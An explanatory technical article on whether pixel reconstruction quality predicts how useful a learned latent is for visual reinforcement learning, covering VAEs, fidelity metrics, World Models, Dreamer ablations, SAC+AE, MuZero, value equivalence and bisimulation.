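# Does pixel reconstruction quality predict how useful a latent representation is for visual reinforcement learning?

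## Latent representations, pixel fidelity and policy performance

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In visual reinforcement learning, the agent observes the world through images, such as the screen of a video game or the view from a robot's camera. Even a small colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, and most of them matter little for what the agent should do next. Many agents therefore compress each frame into a much shorter code, called the latent representation or latent, and choose their actions from that. Researchers commonly train the compressor by having a second network rebuild the image from the code and penalising the difference from the original. They often judge the compressor by the quality of the rebuilt image too, but a better image does not obviously lead to a better agent.

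At each time step, the agent receives an observation (an image), chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The rewards in an episode, such as a game of Pong, add up to the return, and the goal of learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return. A single image is rarely enough to determine the best action. For example, a still frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. This is called partial observability. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) formalise it in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* with a hidden state that changes with every action. The image and reward both depend on this state, but the policy has no access to it and must choose actions from the history of images and actions. For Atari games, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) use a simpler remedy in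 *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, stacking the last four frames and treating the stack as one observation.

### The autoencoder and its loss

An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that turns an image $x$ into a latent $z$ and a decoder that turns $z$ into a reconstruction of the image, $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both networks to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. Because $z$ is much smaller than $x$, the networks have to learn a compressed code for the image.

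Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), the version that most of the work on visual agents starts from. Its encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each dimension of the latent, and the latent is a random draw from the resulting bell curve, $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is standard normal noise. In the form that visual agents commonly use, the loss for one image is

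$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, N(0, I)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\big).$$

The reconstruction loss is the squared error summed over all pixel values. It follows from assuming that the true image equals the decoder's output plus Gaussian noise of some fixed variance $s^2$. Under that assumption, Kingma and Welling's objective gives $\beta = 2s^2$, so choosing $\beta$ means choosing how large a pixel error to treat as noise.

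The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution for a given image is from a standard normal distribution. If the encoder outputs $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image, the term is zero and the latent carries no information about the image. The average KL term over many images is an upper limit on the information the latent can carry, so raising $\beta$ makes the encoder discard more information.

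The encoder minimizes this loss by keeping the information that reduces squared error most per unit of information. Encoding a background that fills the frame reduces the error much more than encoding an object a few pixels wide. The loss does not include reward, so the object's role in the task makes no difference.

The right value of $\beta$ is also hard to find. Kaiser and colleagues tried a latent of this kind in a network that predicts the next Atari frame, but had to tune the KL weight for each game, usually between 0.00001 and 0.001. Because this penalty was so weak, the latents in training could drift far from the standard normal distribution used to sample them at test time, which led to poor predictions. The team switched to latents made of discrete bits.

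### Measuring pixel fidelity

Pixel fidelity is the closeness of a decoded or predicted image to the true one. The plainest measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference over all pixel values. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

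An MSE of 0.01 gives a PSNR of 20 dB and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30 dB, with higher PSNR being better. PSNR and MSE always rank copies of a single image in the same order.

PSNR can be higher for a reconstruction that omits a small object than for one that keeps it. Suppose a grey 64 by 64 frame contains a four-pixel ball that differs from its background by 0.5 on a 0 to 1 scale. A decoder that reproduces everything except the ball perfectly has an MSE of 1/4096, or a PSNR of 36.1 dB. A decoder that keeps the ball but makes every pixel 0.02 too bright gets 34.0 dB.

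Three other scores aim to match human vision more closely:

- SSIM, the structural similarity index of Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, compares two images patch by patch in brightness, contrast and the pattern that remains once those two are factored out.
- LPIPS, from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, is the distance between the activations that two images produce inside a deep network, with weights fitted to people's judgments of similarity.
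- FVD, the Fréchet video distance of Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, compares the statistics of a whole set of generated videos with those of a set of real ones, using features from a network that recognises human actions.

Perceptual metrics can give very different scores to images with the same squared error. Wang and colleagues distorted a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of 210 on the 0 to 255 scale (a PSNR of about 25 dB). SSIM was 0.99 for a uniform shift in brightness and 0.69 for heavy JPEG compression. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024) reports that FVD, a video metric, rises only slightly when the motion in a clip is badly corrupted, provided the individual frames still look right. The designers of these metrics checked them against human ratings. Those ratings are the appropriate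 test for compressing photographs or generating video, but they don't directly measure whether an image retains what a policy needs.

Fidelity can also refer to either reconstruction or prediction. Researchers can test reconstruction by decoding the latent of a frame the encoder has just processed, and prediction by decoding a latent that a model has predicted several steps ahead. A model may do well on reconstruction and badly on prediction.

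### World Models, the standard example

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) is the usual starting point because its agent has three parts that are trained one after another and can be examined separately. Its main test was CarRacing, a top-down driving game that generates a new random track for each episode and rewards covering the track quickly. The game counts as solved at an average score of 900 over 100 consecutive attempts.

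Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving and shrank the frames to 64 by 64 pixels in three colours. On these frames they trained a VAE, with a squared-error and a KL term, to compress each frame into a latent $z_t$ of 32 numbers (64 for a second task, based on the shooting game Doom). They then trained a recurrent network, which has an internal memory $h_t$ that it updates at every step. Given the current latent, the action and its memory, the network outputs a probability distribution over the next latent, because the future is uncertain. The controller is a single linear map from $z_t$ and the 256 values of $h_t$ to steering, acceleration and braking. It has 867 parameters, against more than four million in the VAE. An evolutionary search, the only stage of training that used the reward, found these parameters by trying out populations of 64 controllers and sampling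 new ones near the best.

They also ran two controllers that had the latent and no access to the memory.

| Input to the controller | Controller weights | CarRacing score |
|---|---|---|
| Latent only, linear | 99 | 632 ± 251 |
| Latent only, one hidden layer | 1,443 | 788 ± 141 |
| Latent and memory, linear | 867 | 906 ± 21 |

All three agents used the same kind of VAE latent, so a fidelity score for the VAE would be the same in every row, yet their average returns differ by up to 274 points. Controller size does not explain the gap, because the larger of the two controllers without the memory has more weights than the one that solved the game. Partial observability is a more likely reason. A single compressed frame does not show speed and gives little indication of what comes next, and the memory supplies both. The spreads in the table cover 100 attempts rather than repeated training runs,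 but such a large difference between the first and last rows is unlikely to be due to chance. The best agent also solved the game even though its VAE failed to reproduce some of the road tiles.

### The state-space model in Dreamer

In *World Models* the compressor is finished before the predictor starts to learn, so the need to predict has no influence on what goes into the latent. The recurrent state-space model (RSSM) trains the two together. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for an agent called PlaNet, and it later became the core of the Dreamer agents. The third of these, DreamerV3, comes from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Its model has these parts:

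- a sequence model that updates a memory, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$;
- an encoder that draws the latent from the memory and the current image, $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$;
- a dynamics predictor that guesses the latent from the memory alone, $\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$;
- three output networks that take $h_t$ and $z_t$ and produce the image, the reward and the probability that the episode continues.

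The policy takes the pair $(h_t, z_t)$ as input, where $h_t$ is deterministic and $z_t$ is random. This split comes from PlaNet, where Hafner and colleagues found both parts necessary. A model without randomness cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its mistakes. A model in which every step is random tends to lose information over time.

The model is trained on three losses, weighted 1, 1 and 0.1. The prediction loss measures the error in predicting the image, the reward and whether the episode continues. The dynamics loss is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the dynamics predictor's, and it trains the predictor to match the encoder. The representation loss uses the same divergence to train the encoder to produce latents that are easier to predict. Neither divergence affects training when it is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), which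 stops the model from removing information from the latent just to make it predictable.

A plain VAE's KL term compares the latent with a fixed standard normal distribution, so all information in the latent adds to the penalty. The RSSM's KL term compares it with a prediction from the past, so only information the model did not predict adds to the penalty. A static background adds almost nothing after the first few frames, while anything unpredictable adds a lot, including a flickering texture irrelevant to the task.

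According to Hafner and colleagues, earlier world models needed this penalty to be strong in complex three-dimensional scenes, which contain detail that control doesn't need, and weak in games with static backgrounds, where individual pixels may matter. DreamerV3 could use one setting for both because it combined a small weight on the representation loss with the 1-nat floor. The image error remains a large part of the objective, and an ablation in the same paper suggests that performance depends heavily on it.

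### Benchmarks

Atari 100k, introduced by Kaiser and colleagues, allows an agent 100,000 actions, about two hours of play, on each of 26 Atari games. Results are usually reported as human-normalized scores, $(S_{\text{agent}} - S_{\text{random}})/(S_{\text{human}} - S_{\text{random}})$, where 0 is random play and 1 is the reference human. Tests of recent world models such as *JEDI* (2026) still follow this protocol, with frames reduced from 210 by 160 pixels to 64 by 64, so an object two pixels wide on the original screen becomes less than one pixel wide.

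The *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) is a set of simulated physics tasks with continuous actions, such as making a two-legged figure walk. Its returns always lie between 0 and 1,000, so they are comparable across tasks, as *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) points out. Its easier tasks are now much less useful as a test, and the experiments in *V-Simba* (2026) leave them out.

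*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduces Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. Each episode has a new map, and the score combines success rates on 22 achievements. The player's health and inventory appear only in a strip at the bottom of the image, so the policy loses this information if the encoder blurs the strip.

### What agents do with a latent

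The simplest way to use a latent representation is to act on encoded frames. The CarRacing controller, for example, receives the latent of a real image at every step, together with the memory. The latent must contain whatever the best action depends on, but the model's ability to predict ten steps ahead matters little because a new real frame arrives at each step.

Dreamer trains its policy on imagined sequences. Starting from the latent of a recorded frame, the policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next latent and reward, and the loop repeats for up to 16 steps. The policy learns from these sequences without decoding them into pixels, and a second network estimates the reward still to come after the last step. Ha and Schmidhuber had earlier trained their Doom controller this way and transferred it to the real game. Once trained, the policy acts on encoded frames, so the latent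 must still contain the information the action depends on. The model must also predict latents and rewards correctly for whatever actions the policy tries during training.

PlaNet has no policy network and instead chooses actions by searching. At each step, it samples many action sequences, runs each one forward in latent space and adds up the predicted rewards. It then samples again near the best sequences, repeats this a few times, carries out the first action and starts over. The decoder helps train the latent representation but is not used during the search.

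Some agents do feed generated images to the policy. Kaiser and colleagues trained theirs on frames from a video-prediction network, so the policy can't see an object that is missing from those frames. In the other three cases, a bad image is a problem only if the latent it was decoded from is also bad, and a decoder can produce a bad image from a good latent.

How a world model is used makes a large difference to the return, even when the model itself is fixed. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five world-model agents, froze each world model at the end of training and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. Returns in Pong range from −21 to 21. STORM's original policy scored 18.7, but the new policy trained in its frozen model scored −21.0. The return fell from 20.8 to −11.6 for Simulus, and from −5.5 to −20.9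 for DreamerV3, which was already weak. Across the 26 games of Atari 100k, the new policies were worse in at least 22 games for each of the four agents that Lu and colleagues had the resources to test.

Lu and colleagues suspect that a world model in ordinary training mostly supplies variations on recent experience, and that a steady flow of new real data corrects its errors. Their own check supports this only in part, since freezing the model midway through training harmed DreamerV3 and the agent DIAMOND but not Simulus. Each agent was trained only once, but drops of 30 points or more on a 42-point scale are unlikely to be due to chance. Return is hard to predict from fidelity because the same finished world model, with one fidelity score, is associated with at least two very different returns.

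### What "predicts" can mean

Let $F$ be a model's fidelity score and $R$ the return of the policy the model supports, for one task and one way of using the latent. The claim that $F$ predicts $R$ can mean quite different things, and evidence for one meaning is often weak evidence for another.

The claim may be about ranking, meaning that among several models, those with higher $F$ tend to have higher $R$. This can be tested with a rank correlation across models. This version is of most practical interest, because measuring $F$ takes minutes and training a policy may take days. It is also the most vulnerable to confounding. Larger networks may both reconstruct images better and achieve higher returns, in which case $F$ ranks the models correctly even though better reconstruction doesn't contribute to the return.

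The claim may be about intervention, meaning that raising $F$ in one model with everything else fixed raises $R$. Holding everything else fixed is hard. Lowering $\beta$ improves reconstruction, but it also lets the latent encode detail that the dynamics predictor cannot predict, which may make imagined sequences worse. The effect on $R$ also depends on which part of the image improves. A sharper background and a ball that was previously missing can each add two decibels to $F$, but only the ball is likely to change how the agent plays. Even if raising $F$ raises $R$ within every model, $F$ can fail to rank different models by $R$ if they differ for other reasons in how well they play at a given $F$.

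The claim may instead be about thresholds. Good fidelity is necessary if no model below some level of $F$ supports a good policy, and sufficient if every model above that level does. A single counterexample is enough to refute either claim. The CarRacing scores are a counterexample to sufficiency, at least for the fidelity of single frames, because a controller without memory scored 632 points using a latent that was good enough for 906.

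If an agent plays well without ever having had a decoder, then training it to reconstruct pixels is unnecessary. But its latent may still contain the information needed to rebuild the image, and a decoder trained afterwards on the frozen latent might recover most of it. The agent's success therefore doesn't establish whether good play requires that information.

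## The view that a useful latent must be able to reconstruct the image

If a decoder can rebuild a frame exactly from its latent, the latent must contain everything the frame shows, including any information in it that the best action depends on. Real decoders are never perfect, so this argument does not strictly apply to them. People who build visual reinforcement learning agents rely more on the practical claim that reconstructing pixels is a good way to train an encoder.

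### What exact recovery guarantees

Write $E$ for the encoder and $D$ for the decoder, and suppose that $D(E(x)) = x$ for every frame $x$ the agent can meet. Take any policy $\pi$ that chooses actions from frames, and build a policy on latents that decodes first and then does what $\pi$ would do:

$$\pi_z(a \mid z) = \pi(a \mid D(z)).$$

Given the latent of frame $x$, the new policy chooses each action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid D(E(x))) = \pi(a \mid x)$. Both policies therefore produce the same episodes with the same probabilities and earn the same expected return. The same argument holds for a policy with memory if it decodes every latent in its history. So the best policy on latents is at least as good as the best policy on frames. It can't be better, because any policy on latents can be run on frames by encoding them first.

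The proof needs the equality to be exact. Suppose every reconstruction is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, measured as the square root of the summed squared error. If two frames share a latent, the decoder outputs the same image for both, so the frames differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. The latent still supports the best policy if any two frames that close together have the same best action, but in many games they don't. In the 64 by 64 grey frame with a four-pixel ball, moving the ball from one side to the other changes the image by a distance of 1.4, when the largest possible distance is 64. An encoder that ignores the ball has an error of only 1 in every frame, but a policy can't use its latent to decide where to put the paddle. Training also controls only the average error, so the error on a rare but important frame can be much larger than the reported score.

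Dreamer makes errors of this kind. *FOCUS*, a paper on world models for robot manipulation, compares reconstructions of a robot handling a can or a banana. Dreamer reconstructs the object as a vague blur, probably because something so small and low in contrast barely affects the loss.

A latent can support the best policy without allowing exact recovery of the image. If pressing the same button is the best action in every situation, an encoder that outputs zero for every frame is sufficient, although no decoder could reconstruct the frames from its output. Most tasks require more information than this, but few require the whole image. A good Pong player needs the positions and velocities of the ball and paddles and can ignore the colours. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that the theory of state abstraction looks for smaller representations that preserve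 either the optimal policy or the value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state.

A latent must be able to reconstruct the image if it has to serve every possible task. Suppose the encoder gives two different frames the same latent. A task could reward going left in the first frame and right in the second, and no policy that sees only the current latent could always choose correctly. A latent that works for every reward must therefore keep all frames distinct, so some decoder could recover them exactly. In practice, no latent has to work for every reward, but a designer who doesn't yet know the task has a reason to keep more information than any one task requires.

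### Pixels as a training signal

The practical case for reconstruction begins with rare rewards, which give an agent little to learn from. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), the journal version of the DreamerV3 paper, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues trained DreamerV3 to find diamonds in Minecraft. An episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, and almost all the reward comes from 12 milestones on the way to the diamond. Each 64 by 64 colour frame gives the decoder 12,288 values to match, so the image error can shape the encoder long before the agent earns any reward.

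Direct tests of this advantage in games with rare rewards can be very noisy. *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) describes an agent that learned both to play one such game, Atari's Montezuma's Revenge, and to predict the next frame. Without the frame predictor, it averaged 551.5 points over five runs, which the paper treats as a significant drop. The standard error was 618.4, larger than the average, so this is weak evidence.

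Pixels are also a useful training target because they don't depend on a particular reward. An encoder can learn from frames recorded before anyone has chosen a task, and what it learns may still be useful when the task changes. Hafner and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn about the world from internet videos in this way.

A pixel loss also prevents a failure called representation collapse. World models need latents that are easy to predict, and the easiest latent to predict is a constant. *CF-JEPA* (2026) points out that an encoder trained only on latent prediction can map every image to the same vector and reach a loss of zero. A pixel loss penalizes this solution because a decoder given a constant latent can produce only one image for all frames, and its error is then as large as the variation among the frames.

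*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) illustrates collapse with LeWorldModel, a world model that has no decoder and uses a penalty to keep its latents spread out like a Gaussian distribution. Without the penalty, the error in predicting latents fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about 0.000002, but planning success on four tasks fell from 92% to 2%, 88% to 40%, 55.6% to 18%, and 74% to 48%. Most of these figures come from a single run of 50 episodes, but the drops are large. The results also show that the Gaussian penalty can prevent collapse without a decoder. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) accepts that reconstruction guards against collapse but argues that it uses model capacity on pixel details that control often doesn't need.

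Some researchers still defend reconstruction. *Critiques of World Models* (2025) disputes the claim that reconstruction objectives do not work, and argues that there is little evidence for the practical use of models that predict only latents, because most demonstrations had been in toy environments. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, make a more limited case. They argue that predicting latents several steps ahead makes them consistent over time but does not explicitly tie them to changes in what the agent observes, whereas predicting the next image does.

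The OG-SPR agent trains its latent by predicting both latents and observations, and has no world model for planning or imagination. On 28 visual tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 500,000 steps and five runs per task, it scored higher on average than a leading agent that predicts latents and a leading agent that predicts observations. The largest gains were on the difficult dog and humanoid tasks. The agents differ in several ways, so the pixel loss may account for only part of the improvement. The results support adding pixel prediction to other objectives, but they don't show that a latent must be able to reconstruct the image.

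### Stopping gradients in Dreamer

The best-known evidence for reconstruction comes from ablations, experiments that remove one part of an agent and measure how much its performance drops. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) reports ablations of DreamerV2, trained for 200 million frames on each of 55 Atari games. Normally, DreamerV2's encoder learns from errors in predicting both the image and the reward. The team blocked one of these signals at a time. The decoder or reward predictor still learned to read the latent, but its errors no longer affected what the latent contained.

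The table gives the median and mean human-normalized scores and the clipped record mean. This measure sets random play to 0 and the human world record to 1, caps each game at 1 and averages over games. The final column counts games against the full agent, treating a difference of up to 5% as a tie.

| DreamerV2 version | Median | Mean | Clipped record mean | Games better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
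| Full agent | 1.64 | 11.33 | 0.25 | |
| No reward gradients | 1.68 | 6.18 | 0.24 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
| No image gradients | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

Without image gradients, the agent is barely better than random play in a typical game. Removing the reward gradients barely changes the median or the clipped record mean. The ordinary mean falls by almost half, but a few games where the human reference player did badly dominate that figure. Hafner and colleagues suggest that a latent not tied to past rewards may generalise better to new situations, which would explain why 15 games improved.

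In DreamerV2, the policy's gradients never reach the encoder. If the reward gradients are blocked too, the encoder still learns from reconstructing images, keeping its latents predictable, and predicting when an episode ends. On most games, the policy then plays about as well as before, even though the latent learns almost nothing directly from the reward.

For DreamerV3, Hafner's team repeated the experiment on 14 tasks from different domains, this time blocking either the reconstruction gradients or the reward and value gradients. Performance again depended mainly on reconstruction, and the reward and value gradients helped on only some of the tasks. The team reports the results as learning curves without a table of scores, so the size of the effect is known less precisely than for DreamerV2, but the tasks are more varied.

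The ablations are weaker evidence against agents designed to work without a decoder. When the image gradients stop, the KL penalty still pushes the encoder towards latents that are easy to predict, and only the reward and end-of-episode predictions push the other way. In a game with few rewards, a nearly constant latent satisfies most of the remaining loss. The experiment therefore removes both a source of information and the main protection against collapse, without replacing either. Dreamer-CDP, a later variant that predicts latents instead of pixels, closes the performance gap, according to Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026).

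### How much to compress

Dreamer was not designed to make reconstruction as accurate as possible. The best weight for the KL penalty depends on the images, and DreamerV2 used 0.1 for Atari and 1.0 for continuous control.

The KL weight can determine whether the latent keeps the four-pixel ball. Suppose the image loss is half the squared error, which follows from DreamerV2's assumption of pixel noise with a variance of 1. Leaving the ball out then adds 0.5 nats per frame to the loss. Suppose also that the ball can move in one of two equally likely directions at each frame, so that tracking it takes $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of new information. With a KL weight of 1, tracking the ball adds 0.69 to the loss, so the loss is lower without the ball. With a weight of 0.1, tracking adds only 0.07, and the ball stays in the latent.

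A low weight is a disadvantage in a detailed three-dimensional scene, because new texture appears across the whole frame as the camera moves. The latent encodes much of this texture, and the dynamics predictor then has to predict it during imagination.

DreamerV3's small weight and 1-nat floor handle both cases. Written out, the representation loss is

$$L_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p(z_t \mid h_t))\,]\big),$$

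where sg means that this loss trains the encoder and leaves the predictor alone. The floor is known as free bits. The encoder can add up to 1 nat of unpredicted information per frame without any penalty, which covers the 0.69 nats for the ball if nothing else in the frame is surprising. A complex scene easily exceeds 1 nat, and there the penalty applies with a weight of 0.1. The formula doesn't guarantee that such a small weight is enough for complex scenes, but Hafner and colleagues found that it worked across their benchmarks.

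The other part of the solution, KL balancing, came from DreamerV2. It trains the predictor to match the encoder faster than it trains the encoder to match the predictor, so an undertrained predictor does little damage to the latent. Removing it lowered DreamerV2's score on 44 of the 55 games and the clipped record mean from 0.25 to 0.16, even though the image loss was still in place. When the DreamerV3 team removed techniques one at a time, KL balancing and free bits mattered most.

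These results suggest that better reconstruction may not always help, even for agents that depend on a decoder. If earlier agents needed stronger compression in complex scenes, they played better in those scenes with a latent that kept less of the image.

### SAC+AE, a pixel autoencoder without a world model

The Dreamer agents learn in imagination, so their results don't show whether reconstruction also helps an agent that learns only from real experience. Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this with soft actor-critic (SAC) in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*. SAC uses stored experience to train a critic, which estimates the return of an action, and an actor, which learns to choose actions with high estimated returns.

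The DeepMind Control Suite is useful for this test because the simulator can also give the agent the true state (the positions and velocities of the simulated body). The table shows average returns on six tasks and includes PlaNet as an example of an agent that learns from images with a decoder.

| Task | SAC from images | PlaNet from images | SAC from true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, spin | 645 | 659 | 945 |
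| Walker, walk | 33 | 949 | 974 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 593 | 861 | 981 |
| Cart-pole, swing up | 758 | 802 | 860 |
| Reacher, easy | 121 | 949 | 953 |
| Cheetah, run | 366 | 701 | 836 |
| Average | 419 | 820 | 925 |

A raw image is a code with zero reconstruction error, yet SAC scored 33 on the walking task when trained from images and 974 when trained from the true state. PlaNet scored 949 from images, so they contain enough information to walk well. A code that preserves the whole image therefore guarantees that a good policy exists, but SAC did not find one in the available training time.

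Yarats and colleagues first alternated between training a variational autoencoder on the images and training SAC on its latents. Updating the autoencoder more often improved returns, but the agent still performed much worse than SAC trained on the true state. They then let the image loss, the critic and the actor update the encoder jointly, and training became unstable. They traced the problem to the random noise in the latent and to the actor's gradients, which changed the critic's estimates because the actor and critic share an encoder.

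The final agent, SAC+AE, uses an autoencoder without random noise to compress three stacked 84 by 84 colour frames (63,504 values) into a latent of 50 numbers. Small penalties on the latent's magnitude and the decoder's weights replace the KL term. The image loss and the critic train the encoder, but the actor's gradients never reach it. Over 10 runs per task, SAC+AE did much better than SAC from images and roughly matched PlaNet. On average, PlaNet closed about four-fifths of the gap between SAC from images and SAC from the true state in the table, which gives a rough idea of how much SAC+AE closed.

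To examine what the latent contained, the team also froze the encoder from the cheetah task and fitted a linear map from its latent to the 8 positions and 9 velocities of the true state. The map recovered these values well for SAC+AE and much less well for plain SAC. New agents given an encoder from the walking task also learned the standing and running tasks faster than SAC agents that started from scratch. That encoder had learned from the walking reward as well as from pixels, so the pixel loss may not account for all of the improvement.

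Another experiment replaced the pixel decoder with one that outputs the true state, which contains the information the task needs and no irrelevant detail. This helped less than the team expected, and in the ball-in-cup task it did worse than having no decoder at all. Their explanation is that a few numbers give too weak an error signal to train a large image encoder. If they are right, some of the benefit of pixel reconstruction comes from the amount of training signal it provides, which a fidelity score for the finished latent doesn't measure.

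### Whether a lower loss means a better policy

The Dreamer ablations and the main SAC+AE comparison test whether an agent does better with a reconstruction loss than without one. They can't show that, among agents trained with the loss, those with a lower final loss get higher returns. Returns might stop improving once the reconstructions are moderately good.

A few experiments vary the autoencoder instead of removing it. Yarats and colleagues changed the number of layers and channels in SAC+AE and found only a limited effect on final performance. Larger autoencoders usually reconstruct images better, so any gain in fidelity probably did little for the policy. Their earlier experiments with the variational autoencoder seem to suggest the opposite, since a smaller $\beta$ improved stability and return and normally also gives sharper reconstructions. But a smaller $\beta$ also reduces the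 noise in the latent, and they prefer that explanation.

DreamerV3 improved steadily as it grew from 12 million to 400 million parameters. The larger versions may well have reconstructed images more accurately, but they also had larger networks for memory and prediction, so size alone could explain the higher scores.

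## The view that latents should be trained without reconstructing pixels

A pixel loss counts every pixel equally, although most pixels have no effect on which action is best. Many researchers therefore want to drop the decoder and train the latent on something else. Their case rests on three claims:

- A policy needs only the information that bears on reward, on the value of a situation and on the effects of its actions.
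- Other training targets can keep this information in the latent.
- A pixel loss spends part of the network's capacity on the rest of the image.

If all three claims hold, a latent that reconstructs the image badly may still be better for control, and a fidelity score mostly measures the wrong thing. But each claim faces a serious objection.

### Value equivalence

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an exact form to the idea that an agent needs to model only part of its environment. A model supplies a reward $r(s,a)$ for each state and action, and probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state. A planner uses these through the Bellman update, which takes a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, and returns a new function:

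$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big].$$

The Bellman update for a policy $\pi$ takes a function that assigns a number to each state and computes a new number for each state. The new number is the expected reward for one step under $\pi$ plus $\gamma$ times the function's expected value at the next state, where $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. Repeating the update from any starting function converges to the value function of $\pi$. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and a given set of functions if they produce the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets.

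Good planning does not require good predicted images. Suppose a serve in a ball game goes left or right with equal probability and earns no immediate reward, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. If the state with the ball on the left is worth 10 and the state with the ball on the right is worth 4, the true update is $0.9 \times (0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4) = 6.3$. A model that sends every serve to the middle, a state worth 7, gives the same update, $0.9 \times 7 = 6.3$. A decoder attached to this model would draw the ball where no serve ever goes, but a planner would still get exactly the right value.

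The equivalence holds only for the chosen function. If a new task makes the left, right and middle states worth 10, 0 and 9, the true update is 4.5 and the simplified model gives 8.1. Adding functions or policies to the sets can rule out more models. If the sets include all possible functions, and the policies between them try every action, only the true dynamics remain. This is because the functions include, for each state, one that is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, and two models that agree on it must give that state the same probability. The requirements for control therefore can't be defined until the relevant tasks and policies are chosen.

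*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) relaxes the condition by requiring a model to give the right value function for each policy in a set, while allowing its individual updates to be wrong. Several different models can meet this condition even when the set includes every policy, so a model can still leave things out.

### MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, the best-known agent of this kind. It came before the theory of value equivalence, which Grimm offers as an explanation of MuZero's success. MuZero has three networks. The first turns the observation into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and outputs the next hidden state and the reward. The third takes a hidden state and outputs its value and a probability for each action. To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of possible action sequences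 inside the model, searching mostly the promising branches, and uses the predicted value at the end of each branch.

Training starts from a real observation, runs the model forward through the actions the agent took, and penalises errors in the predicted reward, value and action probabilities. No loss compares a hidden state with an image, so the hidden states can follow any internal rules that make the search accurate.

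Training on rewards and values alone works extremely well with enough data. *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero* (Popovici, 2025) cites a mean human-normalized score of about 50 for MuZero on Atari after 20 billion training steps. On Atari 100k, where data is scarce, *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) reports a mean of 0.56 for MuZero and 1.12 for DreamerV3. The two agents differ in far more than the pixel loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. But the result fits the main objection to training on rewards and values alone, which is that they provide very little information while the agent still plays badly. EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that also learns to predict its own latents and has several other changes, reaches 1.90 in the same comparison.

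### Bisimulation distance

Value equivalence compares models. Bisimulation compares states, which makes it easier to turn into a loss for the encoder. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. Exact matches are rare, so researchers use a distance. For a fixed policy $\pi$ it is

$$d(s_i, s_j) = |r_i - r_j| + \gamma\, W(P_i, P_j),$$

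where $r_i$ is the expected reward in state $s_i$ under $\pi$ and $P_i$ is the distribution over next states. $W$, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn $P_i$ into $P_j$. It measures that movement with $d$ itself, so the definition is recursive.

Two Pong frames that differ only in background colour have a distance of 0, even though every pixel may have changed. If two frames differ only in a ball a few pixels wide, but the policy wins the point ten steps later from one and loses it from the other, the rewards at that step differ by 2. With deterministic transitions, no later differences and $\gamma = 0.99$, the distance is $0.99^{10} \times 2 \approx 1.8$. Squared pixel error would give the first pair the larger distance.

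The distance also bounds the difference between two states' values: $|V^\pi(s_i) - V^\pi(s_j)| \le d(s_i, s_j)$. An encoder whose latent distances match $d$ therefore can't map two states with very different values to the same latent.

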